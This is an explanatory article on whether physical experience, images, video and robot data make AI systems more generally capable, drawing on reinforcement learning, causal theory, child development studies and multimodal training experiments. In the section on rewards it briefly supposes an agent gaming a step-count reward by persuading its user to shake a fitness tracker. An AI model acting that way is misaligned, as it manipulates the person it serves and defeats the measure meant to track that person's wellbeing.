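Researchers at Meta and New York University describe text as a lossy compression of reality, according to The Decoder. How much this loss matters depends on which details are missing. Writers seldom record how far a wet glass slips in the hand, which is information a robot needs. But they record proofs, programs and experimental results in great detail, and those make up most of general capability. In his newsletter *Learning and Control*, Levine argues that language models succeeded where video models failed because text contains the products of human thought, so a model trained on it can copy mental work that people have already done. However, copying may not take a model far beyond the people it copies.

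### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They add that this data doesn't include theorems and inventions nobody has thought of yet. An agent that learns from its own attempts produces new data, which gets better as the agent does. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

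Silver and Sutton expect agents of this kind to have four features:

- They learn continuously for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They act on their environment and observe it directly, for instance by running code or operating a telescope, as well as by talking to people.
- Their rewards come from consequences. A tutoring agent might learn from a student's exam results instead of from an expert's opinion of the lesson.
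- They plan with a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to, and may reason in ways that no person does.

Human judgement limits an agent even if the agent doesn't imitate people. If experts score cake recipes by reading them, the agent can't learn that a strange-looking recipe makes a wonderful cake, but it can learn this if people eat the cake and report how it tastes.

The claim that imitation can never exceed its source is too strong. Zhang and colleagues, in *Transcendence* (2024), trained a network only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000. When it chose the moves it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Different weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than any one player's choice. But a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Averaging removes individual players' errors,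 but it doesn't remove errors they share or find moves that nobody plays. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects.

Choosing rewards is a harder problem for them. They suggest that a user could ask an agent to "improve my fitness" and that a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, adjusted whenever the user seemed dissatisfied. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which measurements should count, or which should take priority when two conflict. An agent rewarded for steps might increase its reward by persuading its user to shake the tracker. Proof checkers and software tests are much harder to fool, which helps explain why reinforcement learning has achieved most where a program can check the answer. Another blog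 post, *Entry #3*, called their essay "a manifesto of unsubstantiated optimism" because gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning had looked small and fragile. Large gains on checkable tasks have since answered that criticism, but nobody has shown similar gains for goals as vague as fitness.

Learning from experience also works best for a system that already knows a good deal, so it builds on human data more than it replaces it. Levine told Patel that such learning takes far too long without prior knowledge, and that this is why robotics developers begin with imitation. Physical Intelligence, the company he co-founded, has since added reinforcement learning to get past the limits of imitation, as its researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

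Learning from experience doesn't require a physical body. AlphaProof's whole environment was a proof checker, and Silver and Sutton's other examples include agents that use a computer through the same screen and keyboard as a person. Physical experience is slower to gather. A robot that tried to pour a glass of water once a minute, day and night, would need 190 years to make as many attempts as AlphaProof generated proofs, and a thousand robots would need about ten weeks. Silver and Sutton note that waiting for results in the real world may act as "a natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

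### What acting reveals

There is a more precise argument for acting, which is that observation alone can give the wrong answer about causes. Suppose a model watches 2,000 videos of people carrying opaque pots across a kitchen. Half the pots are full and half are nearly empty, but the camera can't see inside. People mostly use two hands for the full ones:

| | Two hands | One hand |
|---|---|---|
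| Full pots | 90 spills in 900 (10%) | 20 spills in 100 (20%) |
| Nearly empty pots | 1 spill in 100 (1%) | 18 spills in 900 (2%) |
| All pots | 91 spills in 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 spills in 1,000 (3.8%) |

In the videos, pots carried with two hands spill more than twice as often as pots carried with one, yet among equally full pots, using two hands halves the risk. Fullness is a confounder because it affects both how people carry the pot and whether it spills. More videos of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong conclusion that using two hands causes spills.

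A robot could find the right answer without seeing inside the pots by tossing a coin to choose its grip. It would then use each grip on full and nearly empty pots equally often. The spill rate would be 5.5% with two hands (the average of 10% and 1%) and 11% with one. Statisticians write the observed rate, here 9.1%, as P(spill | two hands) and the rate under intervention, here 5.5%, as P(spill | do(two hands)).

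LeCun defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. His example is an eight-month-old in a high chair who throws one toy after another on the floor to see whether they all fall.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a related theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). If an agent makes nearly the best possible decisions however its environment is altered, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and how strongly. The reconstruction is exact when the decisions are perfect and becomes less accurate as they get worse.

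A bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent guesses whether a lawn will be wet in the morning and wins the same amount for either correct answer. Someone then runs a sprinkler, which always wets the lawn, on a known share of nights and slowly raises that share. A perfect agent switches its bet from dry to wet when the chance of a wet lawn passes 50%. If it switches when the sprinkler runs on 20% of nights, then 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.5, where *p* is the chance of a wet lawn on the other nights. The agent's choices therefore reveal that *p* is 37.5%. Repeating this with interventions on other variables recovers the rest of the causal model.

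The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of interventions on the individual variables, and must know which one has taken place. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The agent's choice must not change the facts that determine its reward, which is true of a bet on a lawn but not of most things a robot does. The result can also fail in rare environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), a later paper by Richens and colleagues, covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It shows that an agent able to reach many different goals over many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, if it can observe the whole state of its environment.

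Both theorems concern what a capable agent must know, and neither requires the agent to have learned it by experiment. The agent could learn about interventions from those made by other people. Text describes many of these, in clinical trial results, laboratory reports, repair manuals, and complaints that a recipe failed without the baking powder. If one sentence in a cookery book says that using two hands is safer whether a pot is full or empty, a reader can avoid the mistake that the videos encourage. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate an expert's experiments. The agent could then run its own experiments on new causal structures and use the results. LeCun himself points to astronomy, in which people learned to predict the planets' paths without being able to move them.

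As Ma and Narayanan argued, an agent can also intervene without a body. If it changes one line of a program and reruns the tests, it can attribute the new result to that line. A body gives access to causes that people have not written down and that software cannot reach, such as the grip needed to hold a particular wet pot. That is a strong reason to collect physical data for robots, but a weaker reason to expect a body to make AI better at mathematics, where an agent can already test its ideas with a proof checker.

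### Substitutes for robot data

Collecting data from real robots is slow and expensive, so developers look for substitutes, such as simulated robots, videos of people, or recordings of people using hand-held grippers. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine compares these to sporks, which serve as both spoon and fork but do neither job well. A substitute teaches a robot something useful only if the behaviour is possible both in the substitute setting and on the real robot, and the model treats the two settings as alike. A robot with a two-pronged gripper cannot, for example, copy a person rolling a key between finger and thumb.

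Levine expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because a stronger model is better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data, and so learns from each separately. Developers can hide the difference, perhaps by editing human hands out of a video, but this removes information that a strong model could have used. He concludes that substitutes can supplement real robot data but not replace it.

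One reader objected under the essay that the best training is obviously on the task itself, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players, for example, develop most of their skill in drills. Jang, a roboticist who once believed home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes, now thinks the answer is surprisingly little. He says a model can learn general skills from broad data such as egocentric video, then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of that robot's own data.

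*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which Levine co-wrote, provides evidence against part of his argument. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that human video began to help only after a model had trained on sufficiently varied robot data, and that the benefit grew with the variety. The model's internal representations of people and robots became more alike, whereas Levine's essay suggests that a stronger model would separate them. But the varied data came from real robots, which supports his view that substitutes work best when added to real data. He made a similar argument about simulation to Patel, saying that a trainee pilot learns a lot from a flight simulator because the pilot knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft. A model trained on a mixture of data, he argued, has no such aim unless real data supplies it. The remaining disagreement is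 mostly about how much real data to use relative to substitutes.

Physical Intelligence aims to build models that could in principle control any robot to do any task. Levine also hopes that this kind of training will improve abilities beyond physical skill. He suggests that having a task to do teaches a system which parts of a scene matter, and that people use their physical understanding to think about abstract things, as when they say that a company has momentum. He describes himself as "extremely biased" on this question. However, language models already use the momentum metaphor fluently, having learned it from text.

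## Evidence from people and animals

Children are the usual example of minds that learn through a body. They spend about a year looking, grabbing and crawling before they talk. If human intelligence comes from this experience, children who miss much of it from birth should have trouble with language and reasoning in general, not only with tasks that need the missing sense or movement. Psychologists have studied such children, and have also deprived young animals of movement, an experiment that would be unethical with children.

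### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and the carousel carried the other along a matching path, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a visual cliff, a glass-covered platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for learning to use sight (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*).

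Advocates of embodiment in AI need to show that a system learns more from images with actions than from the same images without them, and this experiment made a similar comparison. But the skills the kittens lacked were physical ones, such as judging a drop and stretching out a paw towards a surface, and the loss was narrow even within those. In a follow-up, Held's team let kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they rode. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed it with the other. Kittens that rode first and walked afterwards still learned to extend a paw, though they needed more hours of practice.

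Other laboratories had particular difficulty replicating the original result, and one group suspected that the carried kittens had simply paid less attention. It gave some immobile kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both sets learned to judge depth, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens that learned were not wholly passive, since they could move their heads or steer, but they still learned without walking. The one-eye experiment doesn't rule out attention as the explanation, because a kitten may have been attentive only during the sessions in which it walked. If attention is the explanation, the lesson for AI is to choose informative data, which developers can do without giving a model a body.

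In Held's experiments on human adults, people who wore prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it. Some later researchers found no difference between the two conditions, and a few found that people adapted without moving at all.

### When babies start to move

Babies begin crawling at different ages, so psychologists can compare infants of the same age who can and cannot move around on their own. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews this research. Many of the studies use a game in which an adult hides a toy several times in one spot and then, while the baby watches, in another. Young babies keep searching the first spot, an error that usually disappears at around 12 months. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl, or who had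 moved around in a baby-walker, did better than babies who had never moved around on their own. In a study of younger babies, those with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than those with none.

Crawling is also associated with mental rotation. Nine-month-old crawlers looked longer at the mirror image of a familiar object than at the object itself, which suggests they had mentally rotated the object and noticed the difference. Babies of the same age who did not crawl looked at both for equally long. Dutch children who walked early used more advanced spatial words at 32 months, such as prepositions of place and verbs of direction.

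All of these gains are spatial, which is what the researchers were testing for. Early crawlers may also do better just because they are more mature. The baby-walker results make that less likely, unless parents gave walkers to babies who were already ahead. It is unclear how long the advantage lasts. One study linked early movement to better visuospatial memory in adulthood, but Oudgenoeg-Paz's laboratory found that children's spatial memory at four and six was predicted by how much they had explored, not by the age at which they reached these milestones.

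### Children who never crawled

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2 of the disease can sit but never crawl or walk. If babies need to move around to develop spatial thinking, these children should be bad at it. Rivière's laboratory compared them with healthy children of the same age in three experiments, and none of the children with SMA had ever driven a powered wheelchair:

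- Twelve children, aged 21 to 36 months, looked for an object under one of several cups after the tray had turned through 180 degrees. They did as well as the healthy children.
- Fourteen children, aged 20 to 36 months, tracked an object that moved out of sight among three hiding places. They did better than the healthy children.
- Twelve French-speaking children, aged 24 to 37 months, understood spatial words as well as the healthy children and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard.

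These results are strong evidence that locomotion isn't necessary for the skills that crawling seems to promote, although groups this small could hide a modest deficit. The children had other ways to learn about space. They could see, reach for a cup, and ask an adult to move things and watch what happened. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that asking and watching may have given the children the information that others get by exploring. They also suggest that the children paid closer attention.

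Broader tests give more mixed results. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that people with types 2 and 3 of the disease mostly have normal general intelligence. In one study of 57 children, 83% had an IQ in or above the normal range, and 3% had a mild intellectual disability. Language was more often impaired. In a study of 16 patients across all three types, 73% had a disorder of spoken language, although the average IQ was 102.

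Children with type 1, who without treatment never sit unaided, have more varied results. In a group of 20 treated children, 11 scored below 85 on tests where the average is 100. Their greater immobility is only one possible cause. The missing protein also has functions in the brain, some of the children needed help with breathing, and many tests require a child to speak or handle objects, so studying the disease cannot isolate the effect of lacking movement. The closest to a direct test is a study in which 32 toddlers with type 1 learned to use powered mobility devices. Their social and cognitive scores rose gradually over 16 weeks, but toddlers also improve with age.

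Severe motor impairment can come with much greater losses in comprehension when it is caused by brain damage. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a 2026 review of a vocabulary questionnaire for parents, cites a study of patients aged 2 to 18 with cerebral palsy, in which 36% understood no communication. In an Italian study of babies with type 1 SMA, by contrast, 81% had normal comprehension at eight months.

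### What blind people know about sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a person born blind what light and colour are. Such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old who understood more about sight than Locke's view suggests. When they told her to look, she held out her hands, but when they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket.

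Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, has since tested larger groups of adults. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs are in meaning, using about 2,000 pairs per person. For verbs of seeing and of giving off light, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable. Blind people knew that staring lasts longer than peeking, and that a blaze is brighter than a glow.

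Their knowledge of how particular things look is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 blind and 20 sighted people sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how concisely and consistently sighted people describe each feature:

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | Ease of description (higher is easier) |
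|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew least about animals' colour, although it is the easiest part of appearance to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mainly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red. Inference also misses finer distinctions. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted people both ranked elephants above cows in size, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows.

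The adults therefore lacked only visual details, and they still understood the principles of colour. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes a later study by Bedny's group in which blind people knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

Blindness has a broader effect on vocabulary in young children. In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, whose average age was two, with data on 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about seven months behind on average, though about a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child. They used much the same mix of words as the sighted children. Part of the delay may be social, because a blind child can't follow a parent's gaze, and the parent can't tell from the child's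 eyes which object to name. Blind adults do as well as sighted adults on many language tests, so the delay does not seem to be permanent.

Late access to language affects vocabulary more widely than a missing sense does. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that blind toddlers used fewer highly visual words, such as "blue", than sighted toddlers with equally large vocabularies. Deaf toddlers who signed used fewer signs about sound. But deaf children whose first access to a spoken or signed language came late were less likely to produce words of any kind.

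### Why people are an imperfect guide to machines

Blind children can still touch, hear and walk, and Harnad pointed out that blind people can ground words through their other senses. Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) who cannot walk can still see. These cases show that a human mind can develop without sight or without locomotion, but not that it could develop with no senses or movement at all.

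People also have evolved brains, which can adapt to a missing sense. In people born blind, the region that normally processes vision responds to language instead, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests this may give them extra capacity for understanding difficult sentences. All these children also grew up among people who talked to them and did things for them. A language model has neither an evolved brain nor that kind of upbringing, so it might need experience that a blind child can do without.

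The kitten result is just as hard to apply to machines. A kitten has to learn how its eyes and legs work together, but a model that proves theorems doesn't need to coordinate vision with movement. Even a robot might get the same information another way, such as from an engineer's measurements of its camera's position.

Language models are a more extreme case than any of these people, because a text-only model has no senses at all. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's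 answers. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to things like fairy-tale books than to things like instruction manuals. GPT-4 had therefore learned a good deal about appearance from text alone, although it had read far more text than any person could.

### The gap in words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. GPT-3 trained on about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many, and the model LeCun compares with a four-year-old trains on about 170,000 times as many. Advocates of embodiment argue that something must make up the difference for children, and that the obvious candidate is what they see, touch and do.

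Evidence from blind children weakens the version of this argument that relies on vision. If the visual data in LeCun's comparison made up for trillions of missing words, children without it should need to hear far more speech. Yet the blind toddlers' average delay of seven months amounts to only 1 to 4 million extra words. Touch, hearing and movement, which blind children have, could still make up for some of the missing words.

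Another possible explanation is that evolution gave the brain a better way of learning. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to store much knowledge of the world but enough to specify how a brain is wired and what it pays attention to. People may also learn more from each sentence. Hauptman and colleagues found that blind adults reasoned about why a maker would want an object to be colourful, which works even for objects that nobody has described to them. The researchers suggest that a large model might instead rely on memory and the quantity of text it was trained on. They cite research in which some smaller models got the colour of bananas wrong because people seldom mention that bananas are yellow.

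Children's conversations are also well suited to learning. Parents name the thing a child is holding, and children ask questions when they don't understand. A model learns mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Developers could add conversation to its training without giving it a body.

Finally, GPT-3's text covered law, chemistry, programming and many languages, which no child has to learn, so its total word count is a poor guide to how many words a model needs to match a child's English. Researchers can measure that by training small models on about as many words as a child hears, and can test the embodiment argument by also giving some of those models images.

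## Experiments that add images, video or robot data to language models

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, so it is a good place to check whether images can make up for a shortage of text. The first round had tracks limited to 10 million and 100 million words of text, and a Loose track whose entrants could add other data, such as images. As a group, the Loose entries scored below even the entries limited to 10 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The organisers concluded that current networks are not well suited to learning from several kinds of input at once. The comparison is rough, though, because the teams used different methods.

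*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes how the organisers added a multimodal track for the second round and suggested a dataset that was half plain text and half captioned images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' own baseline models. One difficulty is that captions are a narrow kind of writing, and the image half of the data comes from two collections of them, according to *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025). Training on the mixture therefore adds images but also makes the text less varied than in text-only training.

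Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained models on different amounts of text, with and without images, and tested how well they learned word meanings (*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*). With little text, the models also trained on images learned some aspects of meaning more efficiently. With a reasonably large amount, text-only models did as well or better. Even with little text, images helped only when the models had limited information about how words are used together, because the networks combined the two sources of information poorly. *Language with Vision* (2022) found much the same for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Images improved embeddings learned from small collections of text, but the paper concluded that models trained on far more text than any person encounters don't need images.

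Images can therefore make up for some of the missing text when a model learns from only as much language as a child gets. Commercial models train on trillions of words, which puts them in the range where images no longer helped.

### Images at a larger scale

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text. Some of the models also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The largest model, which used 3 billion parameters for each token, averaged 44.8 on 16 text tests without this extra material and 46.0 with all of it. The images may not explain the gain, because the extra material also gave the model 30% more training and included the text of the captions.

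In October 2026 largely the same team published an experiment that removes this flaw. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on identical words in an identical order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length. The scores of the largest image-trained model are the same in both papers, so all three conditions can be compared on the 15 tests the papers share:

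| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 250 billion tokens of text | 45.36 |
| The same text, plus captions and documents with blanks for images | 45.75 |
| The same text, plus captions and documents with their images | 46.33 |

About 0.4 points of the gain came with the additional words and 0.6 with the images. The October experiment also gives scores by subject for the largest pair of models. None of these tests included a picture:

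| Subject | With images | With blanks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37.8 | 35.2 | +2.6 |
| General exams | 36.3 | 35.2 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | 68.2 | 67.4 | +0.8 |
| Factual knowledge | 40.8 | 40.2 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | 39.3 | 40.0 | −0.7 |
| Logical reasoning | 40.8 | 45.0 | −4.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 44.3 | 39.9 | +4.4 |

The coding lead is weak evidence of spillover, because it amounts to 13 problems out of 542 and each condition is a single training run. About two-thirds of the way through training, the model with blanks led in coding by two points. The large deficit in logical reasoning is just as doubtful, since it was less than one point at the previous checkpoint. Loss on pure text, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary writing, is a steadier measure. Images never changed it by more than 0.13%, and the average change was close to zero.

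The gain in spatial reasoning is better supported. It was measured on 15 further tests, in which a model reads a description of a maze, a map or a pile of blocks and answers questions about it. In one problem, the model had to write instructions for stacking ten blocks in a given order. The image-trained model wrote a correct 18-step plan on all four attempts, while the model with blanks failed every time, once stopping after three blocks. The image-trained model finished 4.4 points ahead across the tests, but its average lead over the 13 checkpoints during training was only 1.9 points, and at three of them the model with blanks was level or slightly ahead. The advantage was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning block towers. It was close to zero for geometry and everyday physical knowledge, where one might have expected pictures to help most.

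The models with blanks also improved at spatial reasoning as they grew, from 15.1 for the smallest to 39.9 for the largest, so most of this ability came from text and scale.

Images would produce a jump in general capability only if their benefit grew with the model. In the October experiment, the benefit grew on one task, predicting the words that accompany a picture. The loss on that task was 3.4% higher with blanks at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. This is hardly surprising, since having the picture helps a model predict words that describe it. On pure text, the gap stayed near zero at every budget.

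Training on images also takes computing power. By the July experiment's estimate, a developer using the mixture with the most images would need about 17% more computing power in total to predict text as well as a text-only model. If the aim is to predict text, a developer with a fixed budget is better off buying more text, at least while more is available.

### Video and recorded actions

Still images lack both movement and action. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, the Meta and New York University study that calls text a lossy compression of reality, included both. The control model trained on 520 billion tokens of text. The others trained on the same amount of text and another 520 billion tokens of visual material, in one of three mixtures:

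- Raw video, without captions. On ordinary web text this model predicted slightly better than the control.
- Captioned images. This model predicted text worst.
- Video, captioned images and navigation recordings, in which the model saw a view, read a movement command and predicted the next view. It was slightly worse than the control.

All three mixtures did worse than the control on a second collection of text less like the training data. Tong and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the style of the captions rather than the pictures, which fits the result for uncaptioned video.

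The navigation recordings count as embodied data. They produced no visible benefit for language, but the experiment can't isolate their effect because no two training mixtures differed only in whether they included the recordings. The network's design may also have limited how much training on video could improve language. Text and images passed through separate feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a model's parameters, so much of what the model learned from video was stored in parameters that weren't used for text. How well a model predicts text is also only a rough guide to how well it does mathematics or coding.

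*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, trained it to predict what comes next in uncaptioned web video, and then taught it to answer questions about images and videos. A control model skipped the first stage. Video prediction raised scores by 5.1 points on image questions and 2.9 on video questions. Nearly all of the gain came in the first third of a pass through the data. But both models scored lower than the original Qwen3-1.7B on two mathematics tests and a reasoning test. In the control, the question-answering training alone caused the drop.

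### Catastrophic forgetting

Losses like this are so common that they have a name, catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many skills. Suppose a developer takes a model that is good at algebra and trains it only on robot recordings:

1. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in the predicted movement.
2. Some of those parameters also matter for algebra. There are no algebra problems in the training data, so no error signal corrects a change that makes algebra worse.
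3. After thousands of steps the small changes add up, and the model can no longer do algebra as well as before.

A simple approximation describes a single step:

change in algebra loss ≈ −η (**g**<sub>algebra</sub> · **g**<sub>robot</sub>)

Each **g** is a gradient, a list of how quickly a loss rises as each parameter increases, and η is the step size. If the two gradients mostly point the same way, their dot product is positive and robot training improves algebra, which is spillover. If they mostly point in opposite directions, the product is negative and algebra gets worse, which is forgetting.

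A well-trained model is more likely to forget. Its algebra loss is already close to a minimum, so few changes to its parameters would lower that loss and many would raise it. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, with an algebra loss of (*w* − 3)² and a robot loss of (*w* − 5)². Ordinary training has left *w* at 3. Robot training moves it to 5, which raises the algebra loss from 0 to 4. If the developer mixes equal amounts of algebra and robot data, *w* settles at 4 and each loss is 1. A model with two parameters could do better by using one for each skill, which may be why large models tend to forget less.

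The most common remedy for forgetting is to mix old data into the new training, which is called rehearsal. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes others. Many robot models consist of a vision and language model with a smaller network attached that produces smooth movements. During training, error signals from the movement network pass back through the larger model and can damage its reasoning. Some developers block those signals, and others introduce the different kinds of data in phases. Liu and colleagues convert movements into tokens, so the model can learn them as it learns words, and still add general questions about images to preserve what it knew.

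Rehearsal makes spillover harder to detect. If a model trained on robot recordings and science questions gets better at science, the most likely reason is the science questions. A fair control would be a model trained on the same rehearsal data without the recordings.

### Early experiments with robot data

PaLM-E, a Google model, is often cited as proof that robot data and general data help each other. To build it, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) connected PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion parameters, to an image-recognition network, then trained the combination on robot tasks, captioned images, questions about images, and text. Robot data made up about 9% of the training data.

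The transfer into robotics was large. Training on the whole mixture more than doubled success on some robot planning tasks, compared with training on the robot data alone. But PaLM-E was worse than the original PaLM at generating text. The smallest version lost 87% of PaLM's performance, and the largest lost 4%. The largest model's small loss was impressive because it also gained robot skills, but the language scores provide no evidence that robot data made the model better at anything else.

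Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) got a more positive result in *Language Models Meet World Models*. They ran agents in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and turned the agents' experience into text, including plans for chores and records of where objects had been moved. They then fine-tuned language models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on this text. To prevent forgetting, they penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for the models' earlier skills. The fine-tuned models scored 64% higher than the originals on average across 18 tasks, and predicted ordinary text about as well.

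Most of those tasks resembled the training data, such as planning a household activity, recognising one from its steps, counting objects or working out where something had ended up. The models became better at reasoning about a home in words. This useful result shows that a simulator can supply knowledge missing from a small model's training text, but it is not evidence of better mathematics or coding. The agents' experience also reached the model entirely as text, so a developer could get the same benefit from well-written descriptions of housework.

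### Current robot models

The strongest recent candidate for spillover is Embodied-R1.5, which Yuan, Huang and colleagues released in June 2026. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision and language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on more than 15 billion tokens from 34 datasets. The data include questions about robot scenes, examples of failed tasks and their corrections, and the paths of grippers and objects. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. Its average score rose from 54.2 to 65.3 on tests of planning and error correction for robots, and from 59.2 to 72.8 on tests of pointing to the right object or place.

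On general vision tests the model hardly changed:

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Embodied-R1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college subjects) | 52.0 | 54.8 | +2.8 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 92.3 | 93.1 | +0.8 |
| POPE (objects in a picture) | 88.1 | 88.2 | +0.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| SEED (general image questions) | 77.6 | 76.5 | −1.1 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 71.3 | 69.4 | −1.9 |
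| AI2D (science diagrams) | 85.7 | 83.3 | −2.4 |

The average over the seven tests fell from 78.6 to 78.3. The 2.8-point gain on MMMU is the interesting result, because its questions cover college subjects such as medicine and economics. But Yuan and colleagues also mixed in general image questions, logical reasoning and instruction-following to prevent forgetting, and their reinforcement learning included mathematics problems. Any of these could explain the gain. It would also be odd for embodied data to help with economics while making the model worse at everyday scenes. Without a control that received only the general data, the gain can't be attributed to embodiment.

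In May 2026, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a vision and language model further trained to output robot movements. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they specialised the underlying model, Molmo2, in embodied reasoning before training it to output movements. They trained Molmo2, which is built on a 4-billion-parameter language model, for 20,000 steps on questions about space, pointing and first-person video, with 8% text to protect its language skills. They then added 1,500 steps of rehearsal on Molmo2's original kinds of data.

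The resulting model, Molmo2-ER, averaged 63.8 on 13 tests of embodied reasoning, up from 46.8. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances and layouts in videos of rooms, its score rose from 26.1 to 74.5, but one of the training sets was made for the same kind of question. On OpenEQA, which asks open-ended questions about an environment, its score fell from 46.9 to 44.7. Molmo2-ER was also a better starting point for a robot model. In a controlled comparison on a set of long simulated tasks, a robot model built on Molmo2-ER succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for one built on Molmo2.

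These gains are in physical reasoning and physical skill. Fang and colleagues tried making embodied data 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image and video data in their rehearsal mixture, and chose 50% as the best compromise between embodied and general tests. This is the most informative detail about whether embodied training improves general ability, because they would not have needed a compromise if more embodied data had raised the general scores too.

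*Qwen-VLA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar precaution in a system that controls several kinds of robot. The team attached a movement network of 1.15 billion parameters to Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on robot recordings, egocentric video, simulation and navigation. It also kept general image-and-text data in the mixture and minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = λ<sub>action</sub> × action loss + λ<sub>language</sub> × language loss

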